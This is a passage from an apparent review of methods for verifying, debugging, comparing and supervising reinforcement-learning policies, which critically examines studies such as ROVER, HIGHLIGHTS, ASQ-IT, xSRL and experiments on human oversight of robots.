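The Pong proof assumes that the ball bounces without friction and has a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step, so it does not cover slower balls. For the real Atari game, Bastani and colleagues had no equations of motion and could not prove that the policy never loses. They could only measure, for a few states, how much the state could change without changing the policy's action.

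For cart-pole, the gap between the headline and what was proved is wider. The requirement was that the pole never falls too far, but the solver proved this only for the first ten time steps, using a simplified linear version of the physics that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright. Both simplifications are reasonable and clearly stated, but a summary reading "proved safe" would mislead anyone who didn't know about them. The researchers also tried to prove a stronger property, that the pole settles at its upright position, and found that neither the tree nor the original network had it. Both still had perfect scores, because the score only required the pole to stay up.

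Proofs about physical robots rest on more assumptions. Tumova and colleagues note that no perfect model of a robot and its surroundings exists. Quartey, whose robots plan from instructions in ordinary language, makes the claim of correctness depend on translating the instruction correctly into logic, matching its words to the right objects in the scene, and accurately modeling what the robot's actions do. If any of these is wrong, the robot can violate the requirement even though the proof is valid.

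Proving that the delivery robot in Tallinn never enters a crossing when the lamp is red would require a model of how its detector behaves with illuminated advertisements at night, which is much harder to write than the physics of Pong. A proof about what the policy does when the detector reports red would not have been enough, because the detector can be wrong. Manganaris and colleagues describe another method for driving systems, which is to search for detector errors that would make the vehicle break a rule, then test whether the real detector makes them.

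A reviewer who receives a proof that a policy meets a written requirement should ask for the specification, the range of starting states, the number of time steps, the equations of motion and the assumptions about the sensors. The reviewer should also check which of these anyone has compared with the real robot.

### A regulator who sees only the runs

Regulators often can't inspect a policy because the manufacturer keeps it secret or it is too complicated to analyse. *ROVER* (Sakano, An and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for that situation. The regulator writes safety rules in English, translates them into signal temporal logic, and calculates the satisfaction margin of each rule on a set of recorded runs. From these margins, it reports how many runs complied, the worst violation, and the average violation among the runs that failed. It can also give some rules more weight. If violations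 are frequent and severe, the regulator recommends retraining. If the worst violation is much worse than the average one, it asks for a study of rare cases. The designer then changes the policy and submits new runs.

Sakano and colleagues acted as both designer and regulator, using a car in the video game Mario Kart and a small wheeled robot in simulation. The designer responded to the regulator's findings by changing the rewards, for example by increasing the penalty for leaving the track, and training the policy further.

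| Rule | Runs complying, before and after | Average violation, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Car: stay below 90 km/h | 30%, 83% | −11.45, −5.25 |
| Car: if off the track, return within 60 steps | 8%, 99% | −19, −19 |
| Car: do not accelerate during a sharp turn | 87%, 95% | −1.56, −2.13 |
| Robot: ease off a sharp turn within 50 steps | 9%, 36% | −0.01, −0.01 |
| Robot: reach the goal within 800 steps | 18%, 54% | −0.48, −0.31 |
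| Robot: move away from an obstacle within 50 steps | 45%, 67% | −0.14, −0.13 |

After retraining, compliance rose for every rule, by an average of 39.5 percentage points. (The abstract gives 43.8, apparently because a caption reports the rise from 9% to 36% as 53 points instead of 27.) Fewer runs broke the rule about accelerating in turns, but those that did broke it by a wider margin. Margins are comparable only within a rule, since one is in kilometres per hour and another in metres.

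The evidence from the physical robot is weaker. The abstract reports a 27% improvement in smooth driving for it, the same as in simulation, but the account of the physical trial describes only a smoother path, with more turning than in simulation.

Sakano and colleagues call this procedure verification, but it proves nothing about unrecorded runs, and they say that it does not address coverage or rare events. Its strength is that a regulator can tell a designer which rule the policy breaks and how badly, without either of them interpreting a neural network.

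The procedure also depends on the rules being right, and two of them have gaps. The English version of the acceleration rule covers any sharp turn, but the printed formula applies only when the rate of turning is above 1. Turns in one direction have a negative rate, so the formula does not cover them. The robot's obstacle rule requires it to move away within 50 steps of coming too close, so a robot that bumps into a chair complies if it backs off in time. None of the three robot rules forbids collisions. The simulator counts a collision as a failure anyway, but on a real floor the robot might hit something, continue to its goal and still be judged to have followed every rule.

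### What to show the people who validate

No solver would have reported either gap, because a solver takes the formula as given. Finding them requires someone who knows what the rule was for. Software can help that person by choosing what they look at, and both teams that studied validation have proposed ways to do this, though neither has tested them. Siu and colleagues propose asking people which of several specifications is valid, because choosing between alternatives leaves less room for a bias towards approving. They also propose showing example runs next to each specification. Hurley and colleagues propose that software generate varied runs that only just satisfy the specification.

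Runs that narrowly comply are promising because they show where the rule stops protecting anyone. In the guard game, the agent in such a run might be exactly two squares from the guard at step 20 and still heading towards it. Most people would ask what happens at step 21, which is much easier than reading "always[0, 20]" and working out unaided that the rule doesn't apply after step 20.

Selecting runs by low margin is not enough, however. The run that touches the guard at step 25 has a margin of 0.5, the highest possible under that specification, so a tool that listed permitted runs from the lowest margin upwards would put it at the end. The tool also has to vary the runs widely, particularly after a time limit expires and in quantities that are not in the specification.

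Reviewers can also specify an outcome they fear and have a solver search for it. If a reviewer asked for any permitted run in which the robot touches the guard, a solver with a model of the game would find one immediately, and the reviewer would not have to imagine it. This turns part of validation into verification, but only for outcomes that someone has thought of and can write down.

A delivery robot might be required not to enter a crossing when its detector reports red. The software might produce a run in which the robot sets off a tenth of a second before the light turns red. The robot complies with the rule but is halfway across when the traffic starts. A reviewer who watches that clip is likely to see that the rule should also require a minimum amount of remaining green time.

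## Finding faults and judging updates before release

A specification covers only the failures that someone thought to write down. Reviewers find others by watching the policy act and looking for behaviour that seems wrong. They then trace that behaviour to a cause, repair the policy, and decide whether the new version is better. Most research on these steps uses neural networks and recordings of their behaviour, so it also gives some idea of how much a reviewer can do without a readable policy.

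### Choosing clips by importance

A simulator can record more driving overnight than a reviewer could watch in a year, and most of it is uneventful. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, proposed picking out the moments when the choice of action matters most. They measure this with the agent's own value estimates, its Q-function. The importance of a state s is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a),

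which is the value of the best available action minus the value of the worst. VIPER uses nearly the same quantity to decide which states a distilled tree most needs to get right.

Suppose a delivery robot comes to a bench, and its network estimates a value of 9.2 for passing on the left and 9.1 for passing on the right. The importance is the difference, 0.1, so the clip is hardly worth watching. At a red light, the network estimates 9 for waiting and −40 for crossing, so the importance is 49.

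In Amir and Amir's experiments, the software played 50 games of Ms. Pac-Man and kept a list of five clips, each 40 steps long. Whenever it reached a state more important than the least important one on the list, it replaced that one with the new state. Because this could fill the list with five nearly identical states, a second version, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares each new state with the most similar one on the list and can replace only that one.

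The researchers tested the clips on three agents trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games, which scored an average of 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points respectively. Participants watched clips of two agents, without seeing their scores, and chose one to play on their behalf. In the first experiment, with 40 people, the odds of choosing the better agent were 12 times higher with HIGHLIGHTS than with clips from the start of play, and 2.4 times higher than with random clips. In the second, with 48 people, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV did better than HIGHLIGHTS on the hardest pair, the agents trained for 200 and 400 games.

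Clips from the start of play worked worst for the pair of agents that should have been easiest to compare. The best agent took more risks early on, and people seem to have mistaken this for bad play. Participants' confidence was also a poor guide to their accuracy. For one pair in the first experiment, they were significantly more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that people cannot tell what a short summary has left out.

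Researchers still use HIGHLIGHTS as a standard for comparison, for example in *From Actions to Words* (2025). But its formula is less suited to finding faults than to choosing the better player, because it relies on the agent's own estimates and can miss a danger that the agent has misjudged. If the delivery robot's network mistakes a red light for green, it might estimate 9.5 for crossing and 9 for waiting. The importance is then only 0.5, so the most dangerous moment of the journey ranks little higher than the bench. Amir and Amir acknowledge that poor agents may fail to recognise important states, and suggest combining the estimates of several agents.

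The formula also works badly when an agent has many possible actions, because one of them is nearly always terrible. A car on an empty motorway could swerve into the barrier at any moment, so the formula would rate every moment as important. In *I Don't Think So* (2021), Amitai and Amir use a later version that subtracts the value of the second-best action instead of the worst. This version ignores the option of swerving, but it also gives a low score to a moment with two good actions and one fatal one.

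### Steering the policy somewhere new

A summary can include only situations that the recorded runs reached. If a robot always started in the same room during training and went straight to its goal, no selection of clips will show how it behaves in the other rooms. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, get round this by handing the controls to a second policy for a while:

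1. Run the policy under review and pause it at a random moment.
2. Let an exploratory policy drive for a fixed number of steps, towards a wide variety of states.
3. Hand control back and record what the policy under review does from there.

The exploratory policy reaches each state through legal moves, so every state it finds is reachable, at least in the simulator. If an engineer instead placed the robot in random positions, it might never be able to reach some of them on its own.

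Frost and colleagues tried this with an agent that had learned to reach a goal from one of four rooms and usually failed from another. Three groups of ten people each watched ten clips. The first group saw random clips, the second saw clips in which the policy was most certain of its action, and the third saw clips produced by the new method. They then saw the agent start in the room where it usually failed, and chose which of three continuations was real. The groups were right 4%, 15% and 36% of the time, respectively, compared with 33% for guessing.

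The first two groups did far worse than chance, probably because all their clips started in the room where the agent did well. One of the false continuations always reached the goal, and people who had seen mostly successes would pick it. Frost and colleagues noticed that many participants assumed an agent that does well in one situation does well everywhere. The third group's result is within sampling error of chance, so the new clips seem to have removed a false impression without giving people a correct one.

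In a second task, participants predicted whether the agent would succeed from a given position. The groups scored 63%, 64% and 69%, with no significant differences. Each policy in this task could succeed from only one of the four rooms, and the questions covered all four. If the questions were divided evenly among the rooms, always answering "fail" would have scored about 75%, higher than any of the groups.

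The researchers wrote the exploratory policy by hand, which was possible only because the rooms were simple. Exploration also cannot find anything that the simulator lacks, such as an illuminated advertisement. Even so, the result for the first two groups suggests that anyone who approves policies from a developer's videos should ask where the clips start and whether the robot will start from the same places in use.

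### Asking for clips

*ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets reviewers search a library of recorded runs for the kinds of clips they want to see. A domain expert first defines yes-or-no descriptions of a state, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car", and software applies them to every step in the library. The reviewer then uses drop-down menus to specify how a clip should start and end, and what should change or stay the same in between. The software translates this into a temporal-logic formula and searches the library, which takes about a fifth of a second. For instance, a reviewer could ask for clips in which the car starts in lane 1 behind another vehicle, gets clear of it, and finishes in lane 4.

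The first of two user studies tested whether lay people could use the menus. Forty took part, but the researchers excluded two for finishing suspiciously fast. After about ten minutes of training, participants matched queries to clips and to written descriptions in six questions with four options each. Accuracy was about 90% on four of the questions and better than chance on all six. About 90% of the mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip.

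Participants also wanted to ask about the car's speed and its distance from other cars, but the menus didn't offer these options, so a reviewer using them could not search directly for a fault that occurs only at high speed. An empty result means only that the library contains no matching clip.

The second study asked 13 graduate students with some training in AI to find a fault. The researchers built a faulty driver from two policies. One drove normally until the car was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen. The other policy then took over and tried to crash. Participants knew that the car was trying to collide with others. They watched two clips of this happening and proposed what might trigger it, then tested their ideas with either ASQ-IT or a set of 40 clips chosen by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. An exact answer scored 3 points and a partly correct one scored 1. In the first round, participants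 could also score 2 by including the exact answer among several guesses.

| | ASQ-IT (8 people) | HIGHLIGHTS (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Average score for first guesses | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Average score for final answer | 1.88 | 1.4 |
| Exactly right at the end | 4 | 1 |
| Average number of clips watched while testing | 30 | 47 |

One ASQ-IT user had two hypotheses, "lane 2 and above a car" and "above a car". The first query returned clips of the car losing control. The second returned mostly clips from lane 2, which could not distinguish the two hypotheses, so the participant asked for clips that started in lane 3 and ended in lane 4. After also ruling out lane 2 on its own, the participant reached the right answer. Participants using HIGHLIGHTS could not search for such counterexamples. One of them said, "Watching the same behavior again and again would not help my confidence". Three of the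 five had the right answer but replaced it with a vaguer one.

These observations convincingly explain why queries might help, but the samples are too small to show that they do. If the tools were equally good, a lead at least as large as four out of eight against one out of five would occur by chance about 32% of the time. The HIGHLIGHTS group's fall from 2.0 to 1.4 is also partly due to the scoring, because participants had to commit to a single final answer and nobody could keep a score of 2. A researcher sat with every participant, which may also have influenced them.

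Amitai and colleagues suggest that reviewers start with HIGHLIGHTS to get a general idea of the policy, then use queries to test their suspicions. This seems sensible, since the people with HIGHLIGHTS made better first guesses but had no good way to check them.

### Tracing a failure to its cause

A clip may show that a robot failed without showing why. Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, generate pictures of the situation in which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. Their agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the result of each action. They train a second model on the same recordings in reverse order, so that it predicts backwards. The forward model predicts the result of the action the user wanted, and the backward model uses that result to reconstruct the earlier state that would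 have led the agent to choose that action. The user compares the picture of that state with what was really there.

In an online trial, 70 people watched a simulated robot fail to make coffee in a fictional world where the ingredients might include lava. In each of four scenarios, the researchers had changed something in the robot's surroundings, and participants had to identify the change by choosing one of four objects and one of four phrases describing what had happened to it. A random guess had a 1 in 16 chance of being right. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 participants also saw the generated pictures.

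| What the researchers changed | Right with pictures | Right without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the robot didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four scenarios | 64.9% | 26.5% |

This trial has the clearest result of the controlled trials on tracing causes. The difference was significant in every scenario, and people with the pictures took no longer to answer than people without them.

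The design, however, made the task easier than real debugging. The researchers trained the agents in a world where nothing ever moved, so that any change would confuse them. A picture of what the agent needed to see therefore probably resembled the original kitchen, and participants could find the answer by spotting the difference. A photograph of the kitchen before the change might have helped as much, but no group received one. The researchers also chose the snapshots and always included the moment when the robot first went wrong. Finding that moment often takes much of the effort in real debugging.

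Participants who saw the pictures reported more trust and more satisfaction. Singh and colleagues count the extra trust as a success, although every robot these participants watched had failed at its task.

### The wrong paddle

When a policy's inputs have names, a reader may be able to see the cause of a fault in the policy itself. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) describes game-playing policies built in stages. The first stage finds the objects on the screen and their positions. The second works out relations between them, such as distances and speeds. A decision tree then uses these to choose the action. The early stages are called concept bottlenecks because all information has to pass through quantities that people have defined, so the tree has no unexplained inputs like F13.

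In Pong, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down, so its height is a good guide to the ball's height. Researchers found that agents could learn to position their own paddle by the opponent's paddle instead of by the ball. This worked well in the normal game, but when the researchers made the opponent invisible and left it playing, a neural network that had been scoring highly could not catch the ball.

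Saliency maps had not revealed this in advance. For networks trained on Pong, they highlight the ball and both paddles, which looks like sensible play. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that such maps don't explain the agent's reasoning. In an earlier study, *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017), the map for a strong Pong network highlighted little except the network's own paddle as the ball approached. The researchers attributed this to the ball and the opponent moving so predictably that the network hardly needed to track them. That network may have played differently, but a reader of either map would have had to guess how the network used the highlighted objects.

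To correct the fault, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent's position from the distances available to the policy, so during training it had to learn to use the ball instead. An ordinary network has no list of distances to edit, but an engineer might get a similar result by hiding the opponent in some of the training games.

This case shows that people can use a readable layer to find a fault that nobody knew about, in a game that researchers had studied for years. Nobody had planted the fault, unlike those in the trials of ASQ-IT and world models, and anyone can check it by hiding the paddle. But the people who found it had built the method, knew the game well and chose which discovery to publish, so the case doesn't show how often readers of such trees find faults, how many they miss, or whether the same team would have found this one as quickly with other tools.

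The method also depended on reliable information about the objects. Delfosse and colleagues took this information from existing software for Atari games so they could concentrate on how the policy made decisions. A tree built this way would not reveal a misread signal like the one in Tallinn.

Blüml and colleagues have since looked for shortcuts without reading policies at all. Their software changes values in a game's memory to produce altered versions, more than 224 of them across over 33 games. Most are meant to be easier than the original. In one, the cars stop moving in a game about crossing a road. The researchers tested several kinds of agent on 17 games, and every kind did significantly worse on the altered versions. The agents with concept bottlenecks lost the least, about 20%. To check that the altered games were not simply harder, the researchers also tested 128 people, who adapted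 far better than the agents did. (The team overlaps with the one that found the Pong shortcut, so this is not independent confirmation.)

A reviewer can run tests like these on any policy. In Pong, the tree provided a reason to hide the opponent's paddle first. The screen has only three moving objects, so a tester without the tree could have tried hiding each in turn. But a robot on a street might rely on any of hundreds of things, so a readable policy could save a lot of searching.

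Whether it does so in practice remains untested. None of these studies compares developers who have a readable policy with developers who have an opaque one and good tools, and no controlled trial seems to have done so. In the ASQ-IT study, both groups investigated a neural network. The trial of world models compared participants who received an explanation of a network with participants who received none, and the Pong case had no comparison group. A fair trial would give both groups the same simulator and search tools, and count the faults and false alarms each group reported in a fixed time.

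### Repairing a policy and checking the repair

Once a team has found a fault, it can retrain the policy or add a safeguard around it. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that uses explanations to find unsafe behaviour, patch it and check the result. The first step is to train two estimators on runs of a fixed policy. One predicts future reward and the other future penalties for breaking safety rules, such as by hitting a wall. Software then groups similar states and draws the policy as a graph. Each node is a group of states with an English description and both estimates, and each arrow is an action with its probability.

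The procedure then continues as follows:

1. Mark the states where the estimated risk is above a threshold.
2. Run the policy again, but force it to take harmful actions in some of those states.
3. Compare the graphs from before and after, to see where the policy gets into trouble.
4. Add a shield. When the estimated risk of the policy's chosen action is too high, a separate safety policy chooses instead.
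5. Draw a new graph of the patched policy.

In a simulated navigation task, forcing harmful actions half the time cut the agent's safety score by about 72%. The attack did less damage to the patched versions and had little effect on the best of them. Patching didn't require retraining the original policy. The test reveals states with little room for error, but it doesn't show that the policy would make such errors unprompted, because the attacker overrides its choices.

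Shefin and colleagues did the attacking and patching themselves, and the 270 people in their user studies only answered questions about the results. Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation for an agent with one of three safety mechanisms, which gave nine groups of 30. They said what the agent would probably do in a risky state, why, and whether it would succeed. They also judged which was safer, an agent with a safety mechanism or one without.

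| Explanation | Right about the unprotected agent | Right about the protected agent | Chose the safer agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates for single states | 48% | 69% | 70% |
| Graph without estimates | 60% | 74% | 84% |
| Graph with estimates (xSRL) | 60% | 77% | 81% |

The graphs helped people more than isolated numbers did. Adding the estimates to the graph made no clear difference. The graph with estimates led the plain graph by about four points for the protected agent, but that is roughly one standard error, and the plain graph did as well or slightly better on the other two measures.

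The researchers present these studies as evidence of trust, but the questions mostly measured comprehension. The only rating they report is people's confidence about which agent was safer. In the nine groups, between 43% and 72% of these ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Many people felt sure of their choice, but that doesn't show that they trusted the agents to the right degree. It also doesn't show that the explanations made them surer, because every group had one. Participants had also watched videos in which the unprotected agent failed under attack and the protected one succeeded, so they may have chosen the safer agent without using the explanation.

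The graphs were not very accurate either. The action in the graph matched the agent's real action 63% of the time for the original agent without an attack, but only 32% to 34% of the time for the protected agents. A developer who checks a repair by reading the new graph is therefore using a graph that is usually wrong about the agent's next action.

The risk estimator is another weakness, because the procedure uses it to find the fault, trigger the shield and label the new graph. If it wrongly rates a state as safe, the attack won't target that state, the shield won't act there, and the new graph will show nothing unusual. Teams using this procedure should also count actual collisions in fresh runs, including runs that start in states with low estimated risk.

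### Is the new version better?

Fixing a policy can cause new problems, so reviewers have to compare the old policy with the new one. In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat tested four ways of helping people do this. They recruited 308 people online and analysed the responses of 280, after excluding those who failed an attention check or gave no relevant feedback.

The agent moved around a grid with coloured balls and lava. It gained 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for lava and 0.1 for every step. Participants knew these values and played three practice games. Then, in each of five rounds, they watched the agent play and corrected any moves they disagreed with. The system had a small bank of ready-made policies with different preferences, and it offered whichever available policy agreed best with the participant's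 corrections so far, without retraining the agent.

Participants knew that an update could make the agent worse. What they saw next depended on their group:

- No demonstration (69 people): a message saying that the system had updated the agent. These people had no choice about accepting it.
- Same scene (62 people): the old and new policies side by side, on the board where the participant had just given feedback.
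- Random scene (76 people): both policies on a board drawn at random from a set of 18.
- High contrast (73 people): both policies on the board where their scores differed most.

The people in the last three groups then chose whether to keep the old policy or accept the new one. The researchers counted a choice as right if the chosen policy had the better average score over all 18 boards. In the group with no demonstration, 65% of the updates were improvements by this measure, so someone who accepted every update would be right roughly 65% of the time.

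People who saw the high-contrast board made the right choice most often. The difference was largest for harmful updates, which they judged correctly 72.7% of the time, against 42.0% for people who saw the same scene again. The people who saw the same scene therefore accepted most of the updates that made the agent worse. This resembles the bias towards approving in Siu and colleagues' study of specifications, but here it has an additional cause. The system had picked each update to fit the participant's corrections, many of which came from the board they were looking at, so the new policy often did look better there.

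The same scene was the best display for the narrower question of whether the update had helped on that particular board. When the update was an improvement, people who saw the same scene judged this correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the high-contrast board. Replaying the original scene is therefore a good way for an engineer to check whether a repair fixed the original fault, but it won't show what the repair did elsewhere.

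None of this showed in the satisfaction scores, which averaged 4.98 for the same scene, 4.90 for high contrast and 4.61 for the random scene, with no significant differences. People who saw the same scene were significantly more likely to agree that the explanations helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, which was probably true for that board.

Better choices also led to better agents. After five rounds, the average score was 9.77 with high contrast, 9.02 with random scenes and 8.11 with no demonstration. Participants then chose whether they or the agent would play for a cash bonus. The high-contrast group chose the agent most often, although only the difference from the random group was statistically significant. It was also the only group in which people who chose the agent had significantly better agents than people who didn't, which suggests that participants in this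 group had some idea of how good their agents were.

Some of the reported test statistics are too large to come from one value per participant, so the researchers must have treated several judgements by the same person as independent, which makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The groups also judged somewhat different updates, because each person's corrections and earlier choices determined what came next. The 31-point gap is probably too large for either problem to explain fully, but its exact size is uncertain. The participants were not professional reviewers, and the game was simple enough that most thought they could play it better than the agent.

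The greatest obstacle to using this method elsewhere is that the system relied on a known scoring rule to choose the high-contrast board. It calculated both policies' scores and picked the board where they differed most. A system that can do this for all 18 boards can also calculate which policy has the better average, so nobody needs to watch a demonstration. In practice, reviewers are useful mainly when the scoring rule may be wrong or incomplete, and clips chosen by that rule may not show the problems it misses.

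Even with the right scoring rule, showing only the board where the two policies' scores differ most can mislead people. Suppose the new policy scores 12 points more than the old one on one unusual board and 1 point less on each of the other 17. The new policy is worse on average, but the high-contrast demonstration shows it winning easily. Showing several boards, including some that the old policy wins and some that the new one wins, would reduce this risk.

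Reviewers can compare the policies by where they disagree instead of by score. Amitai and Amir's *I Don't Think So* describes a method that runs the agents, finds states where they would choose different actions, and builds clips around those states. The reviewer can then judge which behaviour is preferable without an agreed definition of "better". Many disagreements are trivial, such as which side of a bench to pass, so the software still has to rank them. The team can base the ranking on simple outcomes that matter under almost any definition of "better", such as a collision, a near miss or a failure to arrive.

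Hiding which version is new may also help. Participants in the update study knew which one was new, so those who assumed that updates are improvements could rely on that assumption. If the clips were labelled only A and B, reviewers would have to judge the versions by their behaviour.

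## Supervising a policy while it runs

A supervisor watching robots in use may have only a few seconds to decide whether to stop the policy or let it continue, and nearly everything on the screen is uneventful. The choice is simpler than comparing two versions of a policy, but a reviewer doing that can replay a clip repeatedly. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats this kind of monitoring as signal detection, in which a person looks for cues that something is going wrong. It warns that people may miss those cues because of a badly designed display, too little time, poor training or wandering attention.

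### Hits and false alarms

Two rates measure how well a supervisor chooses which episodes to stop. The hit rate is the share of failing episodes that the supervisor stops in time, and the false-alarm rate is the share of sound episodes that the supervisor stops. Neither rate is very informative alone, because a supervisor can get a perfect hit rate by stopping every episode or avoid false alarms by stopping none.

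Suppose 2% of a delivery robot's trips will fail unless a supervisor stops them. The supervisor catches 80% of these but also stops 10% of the trips that would have succeeded. In 1,000 trips, the supervisor stops 16 of the 20 that would have failed and 98 of the 980 that would have succeeded. Only 16 of the 114 stops, or 14%, are therefore necessary, and 4 trips, or 0.4%, still fail.

The table shows how these numbers change with a different supervisor or a better policy.

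| Per 1,000 trips | Warranted stops | Needless stops | Missed failures | Share of stops warranted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 16 | 98 | 4 | 14% |
| Supervisor catches 90% of failures | 18 | 98 | 2 | 16% |
| Supervisor stops 5% of sound trips | 16 | 49 | 4 | 25% |
| Both improvements | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| More cautious supervisor (catches 95%, stops 30% of sound trips) | 19 | 294 | 1 | 6% |
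| Better policy (failures loom in 1% of trips) | 8 | 99 | 2 | 7% |

Understanding the policy could help a supervisor catch more failures and make fewer needless stops. A supervisor who knows that the robot's detector struggles near illuminated advertisements can check the traffic light at those junctions and catch more failures. One who knows that the robot always hesitates at a kerb won't stop it for hesitating. A supervisor who is merely more cautious will also catch more failures, but will make many more needless stops.

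In the last row, the improved policy fails on fewer trips, but this also means that only 7% of the supervisor's stops are now right. That may make the supervisor reluctant to use the button.

Stopping a policy can be worthwhile even if few of the stops are warranted. If a needless stop wastes one minute and a failure does as much harm as a 100-minute delay, the 98 needless stops in the original example waste 98 minutes, while the 16 prevented failures save the equivalent of 1,600. The calculation would be different for a car on a motorway, where stopping is itself dangerous.

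### When stepping in doesn't help

These calculations assume that every warranted stop prevents a failure. *Body and Soul* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI model supervised a robot's policy and could take over. The policy failed in 85 scenes when working alone, and completed 37 of them with the supervisor. The supervisor intervened in 46 of the 48 scenes that still failed, so the usual problem was an unsuccessful correction. It also intervened in all 11 scenes that the policy completed alone but failed under supervision. In three of these, the supervisor's grasp missed and its takeover tool then kept the gripper closed, preventing a second attempt.

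If only half of the warranted stops in the delivery example prevented a failure, 12 trips in 1,000 would fail instead of 4, although the hit rate would still be 80%.

People can also intervene without helping. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. They could intervene once in each tunnel by marking a point for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

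Novices intervened earliest, often as soon as the robot stalled, while more experienced people gave it time to free itself. The robot covered more ground after help from intermediate or experienced participants than it did alone, but novices' help made no significant difference. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. It had no serious difficulty there until late in the run, when it turned back into a tunnel it had already explored. Only a few participants noticed and corrected that mistake.

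Novices were still as confident as the experienced participants, with average ratings of 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, so the novices were poorly calibrated. Intermediate participants averaged only 4.2. These ratings came from 19 people, and only five participants in the whole study counted as experienced. The analysis also treated each person's four interventions as independent, which overstates the certainty of its results.

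### Choosing which car to stop

Menkes, Hallak and Amir (2025), in *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator*, studied whether seeing a policy's behaviour beforehand helps people decide when to take over. In their formal model, a person can take control at any step, for a fixed number of steps and with a fixed penalty. Taking over is worthwhile if the person would outperform the agent by more than the penalty. The person therefore has to predict what the agent will do, as well as judge what it should do.

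An experiment tested this with a simulated car on a four-lane highway. The car drove normally in three lanes but was deliberately given a crude policy in the leftmost lane, where it repeated a single action, either accelerating or slowing down. Each of the 160 participants watched a summary made up of five recorded episodes, then answered ten questions. Each question showed two paused scenes, and participants chose the one in which they would take over. Only the five questions that had a right answer counted.

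Everyone saw a summary, and the researchers scored each summary by training a program to imitate the car from its five episodes alone, then measuring how well the program predicted the car's actions in other episodes. People who saw a high-scoring summary were better at choosing the scene that needed a takeover than people who saw a low-scoring one (p = 0.02).

The study shows that the choice of episodes matters, but it did not compare having an explanation with going without one, so a low-scoring summary could have been worse than none. An earlier pilot gives some reason to suspect this, because participants who had seen collisions in a summary tended to match it with other clips containing collisions, regardless of the car's speed or lane changes.

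The test also doesn't measure either rate, because participants had to stop exactly one car in each pair and could not stop both or let both continue. Trouble was present in every question that counted, whereas a real supervisor might wait hours for it. Participants also never had to take control of a moving car. The result suggests that a good summary helps people recognise a faulty situation when they are looking for one, which is only part of supervision.

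### Working beside a visible decision tree

A supervisor sees a summary before the work starts, but could also see the policy itself on screen while it runs. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* reports two experiments with this arrangement in the building game Minecraft. A person built a house from 89 parts while a software agent gathered materials and made some of the tools. The agent used two decision trees, each with four leaves. One inferred what the person was doing, and the other used that inference to choose the agent's next action.

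In the first experiment, 48 people watched recorded play under three conditions: no explanation, a short status phrase such as "Chop Birch Wood", and the full trees with the active branches highlighted. The researchers paused the recording every two minutes to ask questions.

- Perception: neither explanation made a significant difference, probably because everyone could already see the agent's view of the game.
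- Comprehension: both explanations helped, and the trees helped more than the phrase.
- Projection: people did significantly better with the trees than with no explanation.

The second experiment measured how well people worked with the agent. Thirty people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft built the house alone, then built it three more times with the agent, once under each condition. They believed they were working with three different agents, although the policy was always the same. The researchers divided them into 13 "novices" and 17 "experts" based on how fast they had built alone.

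Novices finished significantly faster with the status phrase than with either the trees or no explanation. The trees gave them no significant advantage over no explanation. Experts were slower with explanations than without. They were also slower when the display covered both parts of the agent's policy than when it covered only the choice of action. The researchers suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative agent would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved.

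Overall, participants rated the agent with the trees as more intelligent than the agent with no explanation, and they felt closer to it. But these opinions, like the confidence ratings in the xSRL studies, don't show that participants' trust was well placed.

The experts were skilled at Minecraft, not at supervising policies, and the researchers separated novices from experts only after noticing two clusters in the building times. Both groups were small, so the difference between them needs to be replicated. The task was also cooperative and measured speed, and nobody had to catch a dangerous action. Still, the first experiment shows that a tree can improve people's answers when the game pauses for questions, and the second shows that the tree may not help them while they are busy. A sensible design for supervisors might be to teach the tree in training and show only a short status phrase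 during the work.

### Clear models and large errors

Reading a model can also distract people from the case they are judging. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model. The model was a weighted sum of either eight features or just two, floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the model's prediction. For nearly all the flats, every version gave the same rounded prediction, so only the presentation differed.

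In the first experiment, 1,250 participants guessed what price a model would predict for a flat, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. Those who saw the two-feature model with its weights were best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its weights, although following them would have improved their estimates.

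One made-up flat had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not adjust for there being only one bedroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who saw the model's weights corrected this error less than people who did not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people and prices closer to the US average.

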